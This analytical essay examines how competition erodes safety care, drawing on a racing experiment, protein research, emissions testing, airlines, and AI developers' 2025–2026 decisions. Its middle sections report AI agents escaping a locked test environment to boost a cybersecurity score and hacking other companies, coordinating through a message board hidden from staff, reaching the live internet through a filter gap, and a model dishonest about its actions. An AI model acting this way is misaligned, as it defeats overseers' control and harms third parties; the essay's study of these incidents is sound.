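Two researchers studied how real people behave in a race by paying volunteers to compete with each other. Economists have also measured how competition affects the care people take in their work in three industries. Competition lowered standards in protein research and vehicle emissions testing, but did no clear harm to airline safety overall.

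### A race with a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and put each in charge of a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which took them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which took them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe development also earned more in each round, whatever the rival did.

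At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a "setback" that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how that player raced. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

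The rules of the game may explain the first failure. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum setback risk, a player whose rival always chooses Safe could win by choosing Unsafe every round. But that would usually end in a setback, so it yields about 12 units on average, compared with 59 for choosing Safe every round and tying. A single Unsafe choice would also win, with a 10% setback risk, and yields about 99 units on average. The higher maximum therefore greatly reduced the expected payoff of constant Unsafe play but had little effect on that of occasional Unsafe choices.

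The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the early results. Players chose Unsafe more often in this version, 64% of the time. (A caption in the paper reverses this comparison.) But the three versions ran months apart, and 69% of players in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in the regressions, which control for nationality and allow for paired players' influence on each other.

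After their predictions were refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, $e^{0.607} \approx 1.8$). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after a rival's Unsafe choice.

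That estimate depends on the statistical model. The preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline, gives a coefficient of 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times higher, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper acknowledges that neither figure isolates the effect of the rival's last move, because each choice also depends on everything that came before it in the race.

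The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. In one specification, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, provided both players had just chosen Safe. The p-value was 0.048 with a control for the player's opening move and 0.113 without it. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate has the opposite sign.

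A more basic limit is that every pair competed, so the experiment can show how people behave in a race but not how competition changes their behavior. Some players would probably have chosen Unsafe without a rival because it paid more each round. The paper recommends policies that reduce competitive pressure, which may be good advice, but the experiment didn't test the effect of reducing it. The researchers could have tested this by paying some players the same prize for reaching a set number of steps on their own.

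The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the worry with AI is mostly about harm to other people. Players might have been either more careful or less if they had been risking a stranger's money.

### Racing to publish a protein

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025) report in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lose such a race receive 21% fewer citations and are less likely to publish in a top journal. This penalty is much milder than in a race where the winner takes everything.

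Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how this affects the quality of the work. The field suits the question unusually well because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, provides objective scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. They analysed 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein.

Comparing raced with unraced proteins shows almost no difference in quality. But the archive shows a race only if two teams were working on the same protein at the same time, so a protein counts as unraced even if a scientist rushed it for fear of a rival who didn't exist. Hill and Stein therefore measured the incentive to race, using facts known before a project starts, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Proteins with predicted citations near the top of the range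 were about 60% more likely to end up in a race than those near the bottom. Scientists also finished their structures faster, and the structures were of lower quality.

The quality gap could arise because important proteins are harder to solve, but controlling for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only about 10%. A better check came from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have less reason to fear a rival. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their structures should fall as steeply with a protein's importance as it does for other groups. It fell less steeply, and the difference between the two slopes is an estimate of the effect of competition.

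| Important proteins compared with unimportant ones | Ordinary laboratories | After subtracting the pattern in genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months shorter | Over 4 months shorter |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

Removing the genomics pattern shifts the estimate for time to finish in the opposite direction from the estimate for quality, because the genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate because the genomics groups may also feel some pressure to be first.

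They also ran a survey with the comparison that the laboratory race lacked. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival was either very unlikely or very likely. Those told that a rival was very likely planned to spend an average of 11 months on the project, compared with 17 for the others. Their score on six quality checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the code, was only 3.4% lower. These are stated intentions, and only about one in ten of the biologists contacted completed the survey. Still, a larger survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences gave broadly similar results.

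In the survey, planned time fell by about a third but planned checks hardly changed, so most of the time saved must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from longer hours or fewer side projects. A shorter schedule is therefore weak evidence of how much less care a team is taking. In the archive, though, the hurried work was measurably worse.

Much of the damage was temporary, because other teams later re-solved many of the same proteins and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

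### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much, and fixes the price of a test. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. A regular customer may spend thousands of dollars on repairs, so a garage can lose income by testing honestly.

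The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with one more rival nearby, a garage passed about one more of every 100 cars that should have failed.

Garages cluster in cities, where cars and drivers may differ, so the link could have had an innocent explanation. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. They also checked whether the pattern appeared where cheating would pay:

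- Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles have no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient.
- Mechanics can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer before a test, which is easier with models from before 2001 because the rules tolerate more incomplete self-checks. Each rival raised the pass rate of these older cars by about 0.25 points and that of newer cars by almost nothing.
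- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to shop around, and competition had little effect on whether their cars passed.

It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all three results. The study did not show that any particular garage cheated, but its evidence that competition was the cause is stronger than a simple correlation.

The first rival had about three times the average effect. Similarly, in the small race, adding a second firm caused most of the extra danger. New garages also reacted more strongly to rivals than established garages did. They were stricter than average with no rival nearby but quickly became lenient in crowded areas, probably because they had few loyal customers and could not offer an introductory discount.

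In 2010 the state regulator carried out nearly 7,000 audits, at least one for every garage, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This enforcement may have prevented a great deal of fraud, but it did not remove the effect of competition. Carmakers may respond to rivals in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research, based on emissions measured on the road, in which fiercer competition was associated with more cheating.

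### American airlines after 1978

Until 1978 the US government controlled airlines' fares and routes. It then let them compete, and many people expected them to spend less on maintenance and training. Rose (1991) reported in *Fear of Flying?* that accidents per million departures were 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

The accident rate had been falling since at least the 1950s, and after 1978 it fell about as fast as the earlier trend predicted, so the decline after 1978 does not show that competition made flying safer. Most likely, deregulation made little difference to safety overall while aircraft and air traffic control kept improving. The accident rate was slightly above the trend in the last four years of data, 1987 to 1990, though Rose considered that period too short to judge.

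The rate of airline accidents caused by faulty equipment fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, whereas skimping on maintenance should have raised it. A study of jet engines found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. As with the biologists' schedules, competition seems to have removed some work that contributed little to safety.

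From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death per flight was about one in 11.8 million on established airlines and one in 870,000 on new ones, nearly 14 times as high. That ratio depends on only three fatal accidents among 19 new airlines, so one crash more or fewer would have changed it considerably.

Competition might also affect safety by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents. An operating margin of 5% instead of 10% was associated with about 5% more accidents the following year and at least 15% more fatal accidents. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines and may not hold for the largest.

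A later study, however, found that 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines may be least safe when they are just short of a financial target, because a small saving on safety could be enough to reach it. If so, more competitive pressure would not always mean less care.

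Deregulation also saved lives because cheaper fares persuaded some people to fly instead of driving, which is far more dangerous. One estimate was that this prevented 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose found this implausibly large, but noted that even a fifth of that number would exceed the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any of the previous ten years. This was probably the largest effect of competition on safety, and an assessment of airline crashes alone would have missed it.

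### What protected the passengers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate airline safety after price controls ended. Airlines also can't easily hide a crash, and Rose points out that passengers, employees and insurers all have strong reasons to penalise a careless airline. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, cite an estimate that an accident cost an average-sized airline about $40 million in lost demand. That is only 15% of one month's revenue, so fear of losing customers may not have been enough to keep airlines safe without the FAA, but no study here separates the effects of the two.

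The three industries differed in several ways at once:

| | Protein research | Emissions tests | Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What wins business or credit | Being first | Passing the car | Low fares, good service and a safe flight |
| Who notices carelessness | Experts, from public scores | Usually nobody | Everybody, after a crash |
| Who suffers most | Later researchers | People who breathe the air | Passengers and crew |
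| Who enforces standards | Mainly journals | State auditors | The FAA |
| Effect of competition | Lower quality | More wrongful passes | No clear change overall |

Three cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but they do show that neither visible quality nor a regulator is enough to keep competitors careful. Scientists rushed even though anyone can look up a protein's quality scores, and garages were lenient even though they had a regulator. Competition seems most likely to erode care when speed or leniency is rewarded, the harm falls on somebody else, and nobody who could punish it is likely to find out.

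### How far the conditions apply to AI

AI meets these conditions much more for some hazards than for others. A company that buys a chatbot wants it to work and usually finds out soon if it doesn't, so competition might make developers more careful about ordinary reliability. But some customers want a model that refuses fewer requests, and if it helps one of them build a weapon, the victims will be third parties. Developers competing for those customers are in much the same position as the garages. Weak security is also hard for outsiders to see before a theft, and perhaps even afterwards.

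Hill and Stein say their results carry over to another field only if people agree on which projects are valuable, losing is costly, and extra time improves the work. The first two conditions probably fit AI fairly well, since developers pursue many of the same capabilities and expect large rewards for getting there first. The third fits testing, where another month allows more tests. It fits less well if safety depends on a research breakthrough, which may not arrive however long a developer waits.

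The garage results also suggest that outside testers may not be an independent safeguard. If developers can choose among competing testers, a strict one may lose its next contract to a lenient one, even if its staff have no stake in the launch. A government could avoid this by assigning the testers and paying them from a common fund. It would still have to check their work, particularly for failures that are easy to conceal.

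The airline record is encouraging, but AI lacks some of what made it possible. Airlines had a safety regulator before they began to compete on price, whereas AI companies were competing before most governments had written any rules for them. Engineers and regulators had also learned what to fix from decades of crashes. AI developers can learn in the same way from small, frequent failures, but not from a catastrophe that has never happened.

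Newcomers may need particular attention, since new garages reacted most strongly to rivals and new airlines had the worst record. A safety rule that covered only the leading AI developers would miss companies with little reputation to lose and a strong need to catch up. But the leaders usually have the most capable models, so a smaller lapse by one of them could do more harm.

Mistakes in AI may also be harder to undo. Another laboratory can solve a protein's structure again, and a driver whose car wrongly passed a test will have to bring it back for another. A developer can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but it can't recall a stolen model once the thieves have copied it.

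## What AI companies did under competition in 2025 and 2026

Hill and Stein could compare protein researchers in a close race with others who had less reason to fear a rival. The leading AI developers are all racing, so no one can make that comparison for them, and we have only the public record of what they decided and the reasons they gave. If race dynamics are a common cause of several hazards, the same pressure should appear in separate decisions, such as how long to test a model, how well to guard it, when to publish safety results and what to ask of governments.

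### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each ability requires. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" could create new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

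In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision.

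Google DeepMind and Anthropic, like OpenAI, said their safety measures could depend on what competitors did. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A footnote in Anthropic's policy at the time allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

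Such provisions have a reasonable justification apart from competitive advantage, which is that a second unguarded model may add little risk once a rival has released the first. Suppose an unguarded model gives attackers a 10% chance of carrying out a major attack. If the same attackers could use any company's model for the same purpose, a second unguarded model adds no risk. But if the two models would help different attackers, who succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one attack rises from 10% to 19%, so the second model adds almost as much risk as the first. OpenAI would have to work out which case applied, probably soon after a rival's launch and while it was already losing customers.

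Under these provisions, one careless release could also allow several developers to relax their safeguards at the same time, so an assessor should not treat the companies' frameworks as independent layers of protection.

However, a company that is allowed to loosen a rule may not do so. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was making its safety rules stricter, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

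### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

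In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change partly to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One of its executives told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. This resembles the reasoning in the game theory models where one firm's caution only changes who causes the catastrophe.

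The best rival explanation is that the old promise was unworkable. That would be a reason to replace vague thresholds with better ones, but it doesn't explain why the company's obligations should depend on what other developers do. Semafor describes the promise as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would have to stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. A company with no competitors might also discover that it could never be certain, and Anthropic (2026) said that two years of using the policy had taught it a lot about the policy's shortcomings.

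Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". TIME reported that Anthropic promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Under those conditions, a company that was not leading could continue development even if it considered the risk equally significant.

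The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI companies closely, thought that blaming the change on competitive pressure left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also reports that many observers considered the change a broken commitment. That describes the policy fairly, but not necessarily what Anthropic did next. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, and a manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

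### Testing, disclosure and lobbying

The evidence about other decisions is more mixed. These four date from March and April 2025.

| Decision | Company's reason | Sign of competition | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cuts the time for safety tests | Automation makes testing faster | Insiders blame pressure to release quickly | Automation really does save time |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety report | The first release was experimental | Only the timing, amid rapid launches by rivals | Google reserved these reports for full releases |
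| OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report | It was not a frontier model | Only the timing | The model added little new risk |
| OpenAI asks Washington to override state AI laws | Burdensome state rules could help China | OpenAI names a rival country | Fewer rules save money with or without a race |

The evidence is strongest for shortened safety testing. The Decoder connected OpenAI's April framework to reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The most detailed of these reports, in the Financial Times, drew on eight people familiar with the process and said that testers had days instead of months and that the tests had become less thorough. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

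OpenAI gave a more innocent explanation in its announcement. It said that developers could now improve a model more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it was building automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives". A small update may well need less testing than a new model. But if automation had only made testers more efficient, they would have had little reason to complain that they were missing things. The survey of structural biologists found that people in a hurry can save a lot of time while skipping few checks, so the testers' complaint about thoroughness matters more than the number of days they had.

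The two missing or late reports are weaker evidence. A company can publish late because it is racing, because nobody finished the document, or because its own rules define "release" in a convenient way. Companies would also have loosened some of their rules without competition. OpenAI gave no competitive reason when it stopped treating persuasion as a category within its framework in April 2025. It had decided to track only capabilities that met five criteria, including that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

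In 2025, while OpenAI was warning that state laws could help China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed an attempt to block state regulation before any federal law existed. Both companies faced similar competition, so the race alone can't explain what each wanted from Congress.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the story of the hurried developer, the second way racing led to harm was by weakening security. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a security failure in which its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, escaped a locked test environment and hacked into other companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal Labs as companies they hacked.

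The published accounts don't support recording this incident as a harm caused by racing. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said that the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of their hacking abilities, and that they got around the controls meant to isolate them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, emphasized the agents' misalignment rather than recklessness by OpenAI, even though he leads its closest rival. He also warned against dismissing the incident as one company's failure.

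There is good evidence of poor oversight. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months, leaving notes for one another on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that paying close attention to agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include every run in which a model could use tools.

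It is unclear why the company drew the line there. It now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A developer might avoid that cost because it is in a race or just because it wants to save money. After the Uber crash, investigators could trace the disabled brake to engineers who worried about how their car compared with competitors'. The equivalent evidence here would be a record that somebody proposed wider monitoring and a manager postponed it until after a launch. Without such a record, the causal link between racing and this break-in is a guess.

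Other companies had similar incidents that summer. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to systems during tests after somebody accidentally gave them an internet connection. Shared competitive pressure could explain several failures in one season, but so could a sudden improvement in hacking ability. Amodei believes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, so the jump in capabilities is a likely confounder.

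### OpenAI stops

After the break-in, OpenAI held back four times in two months, which is the best evidence that companies in a race can still be careful.

| Action in 2026 | Stated reason | Sign of competition | Best rival explanation for the caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows work on its Astra model (announced 7 August) | Could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | A rival had dropped a similar promise | OpenAI had publicly promised to do this |
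| Pauses some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | Needed better monitoring and isolation | OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" | Publicity about Hugging Face |
| Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models (about 25 September to 1 October) | An agent had reached the live internet | OpenAI later cites a competitive cost | Pressure from lawmakers and experts |
| Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | More deceptive than its predecessor | Gives up an October launch | Customers dislike unreliable agents |

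The first of these came directly from the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's decision in February. OpenAI kept and followed a rule that required it to slow down alone, six months after Anthropic had decided that such rules no longer made sense. Semafor noted in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI's slower release showed that this claim, taken literally, was wrong.

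The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and work on products continued. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most about five weeks after it announced the slowdown. Nobody outside the company can tell how long it would have taken if it had no rivals.

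On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web reached the live internet through a gap in a filter and used a public chatbot. In its safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped that run and then, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

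OpenAI had other reasons to stop that month. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Computing power was also short. Two weeks earlier, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, had reported that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training could free chips for paying customers, though there is no evidence that this influenced the decision.

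OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain away, since the model had not caused a scandal and was nearly ready. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, soon afterwards, in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

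These decisions fit the pattern from airlines and garages fairly well. A model that breaks out of its test environment embarrasses its developer, and customers soon notice an agent that lies about its work. Carelessness about either problem hurts the developer itself. The record contains much less about hazards that nobody outside the company would see, so the pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI would be as careful with those.

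### Attempts to slow everyone down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

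OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. In a cautious statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI progress might at some point be so fast that the world would need to control its rate. Within three weeks, the company was describing its own two-week pause as pacing. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building ways to coordinate pacing across companies and countries.

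In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unconditionally, seven months after it had given up its unilateral promise to pause. It may have treated the two commitments differently because giving evaluators access slows a company down much less than pausing does.

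In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to block risky training. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

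Most of these measures would leave the rivalry in place but reduce what companies can gain by being careless. The speed limit comes closest to acting on the race itself, because a company that finished a strong model early could not immediately use it to get further ahead.

Amodei also argues that competition can make companies safer. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "almost without fail" become more interested in it. This is plausible, but the models of racing firms leave it out because their firms compete only to finish first. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also suspects that some recruits praise a practice to fit in, which would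 mislead the other companies about how much it matters. Amodei concedes part of this, acknowledging that a leader has more influence over others but also speeds up the field.

Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", the charge that established companies want rules that keep out competitors. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but concluded that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself.

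Companies can both sincerely want common rules and profit from them, as the game theory models imply. The charge that such rules serve to keep out rivals applies more to some parts of Amodei's plan than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, unless the law exempts it, but a wait between generations of models would restrain the leaders first. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying a new federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that cared only about keeping out rivals would have little reason to ask for either.

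The race between states is a separate obstacle. In September Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. A leading company can instead argue that the same lead leaves time to be careful.

On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised a further plan from the company, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and gave its own pause as an example. It has not yet proposed an exact threshold or explained how a developer would pass the first check. It has also said it will work on voluntary standards with or without government support.

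### A record without a control group

Companies cited a rival in at least five of these decisions: the framework provisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise, and OpenAI's lobbying over state laws. This looks like evidence of a common cause, but competition is also a convenient excuse because it makes a self-interested decision sound unavoidable.

Suppose a company that loosens a rule because of competition cites competition 80% of the time, and one that loosens a rule for other reasons cites it 50% of the time. One such statement is then 1.6 times as likely if competition was the real cause, which raises the probability from 50% to about 62%. Five statements would raise it to about 91% if they were independent evidence on whether competition drives such decisions generally, since $1.6^5 \approx 10.5$. But companies read one another's frameworks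 and copy the wording. If all five statements repeated a single common excuse, the probability would still be about 62%.

Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. The testers who complained to the Financial Times gained nothing obvious by blaming the release schedule. OpenAI's remark that its pause hurt its competitive position is harder to judge, since it made the company look responsible and supported its case for shared rules.

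The record is also a poor guide to how often competition makes companies less careful. Companies announce new safeguards but seldom announce deciding against one. Journalists are more likely to hear about a cancelled launch than about a test that nobody proposed because there was no time for it. A count of cautious and careless decisions would therefore reflect which decisions were publicized as much as how companies behaved.

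Even a complete list of what these companies did would not show what they would have done without rivals, but it can rule out extreme claims. OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop some of its work while others continue, and Anthropic's own explanation makes it hard to argue that competition never affects safety commitments. It is still consistent with the record that racing had a large effect or a fairly small one.

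Better evidence might come from the embedded evaluators, if companies let them see how decisions are made. The evaluators could record which tests managers shortened, which safeguards they postponed, and the reasons people gave at the time. If a law later bound some developers and not others, researchers could use those records to look for replacement, as with the mediators between poverty and disease. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but records from only one company would be of limited use for this purpose.

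## Drawing the causal graph of AI risk

OpenAI's shortened safety tests, Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause and the lobbying against state laws each involve a different link between competition and harm. A causal graph shows these links together. Researchers have drawn diagrams of AI risk for at least ten years. Most start with a dangerous AI system and trace what it might do, but competition acts earlier, on the people who build, test and guard the system.

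### Where existing models put competition

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree like those that reactor engineers use. Catastrophe requires six conditions:

- An AI can in principle improve itself until it far surpasses people.
- Somebody builds such an AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
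- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

They added boxes for interventions, such as review boards for risky research, but no probabilities and no box for competition. In the text, they mention a race as a reason to launch early without a mathematical proof of safety, and a competing team as a possible source of interference with the AI's goals. Yet a race could make at least three of the six conditions more likely at once, because hurried teams might build the AI sooner, contain it badly and neglect its goals.

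*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger map of the disagreements about advanced AI, built in software that can accept probabilities. The part of the map about outcomes, which *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* explains, puts competition near the end. In an outcome called "Extreme Moloch", AI does what its users want, but competition among them destroys most of what people value. This part also includes a leading project's advantage over its rivals, because a big enough advantage could let the project dominate the world. It has a box for the speed of progress, since people have less time to correct a misbehaving AI if it improves quickly, but no box for pressure on developers.

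Shorter chains have even less room to represent competition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, and that its goals conflict with ours. A race could raise all three, and if it raised each by a fifth, the product would rise by 73%. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) breaks a sudden AI catastrophe into six conditions, so that people who disagree about it can say which link they find implausible. A chain is useful for that, but a common cause that strengthens several links can't be assigned to any single one.

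Two other methods come closer to ordinary risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces pathways from features of an AI system, such as its abilities and its access to tools, to harms to society. It estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, because AI lacks the long failure record that reactor pumps have. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses phishing as a case study and recommends Bayesian networks, which attach a table of probabilities to each factor in a graph. Analysts could update such a network as new test results came in. Both methods are designed to assess a particular AI system, but competitive pressure also affects which systems developers release.

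Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat "competitive deployment" as a separate pathway, alongside autonomous misalignment, harmful human use and organisational failure. They recognise that these four pathways interact, but a company that neglects oversight under competitive pressure and releases a misaligned system has followed three of them. They give no calibrated scores and no probability of extinction. They insist that each arrow needs its own argument, which is a good rule for anybody drawing a graph of race dynamics. For example, evidence that competitive pressure shortens testing doesn't show that shorter testing leads to disasters.

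### Measuring the pressure

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, a cause of the event, the event's probability, and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. The paper's example of a cause is insufficient testing, which is a mediator in the story of the hurried developer. A list of risks can mix all four meanings, but each box on a causal graph has to be a factor that could take at least two values.

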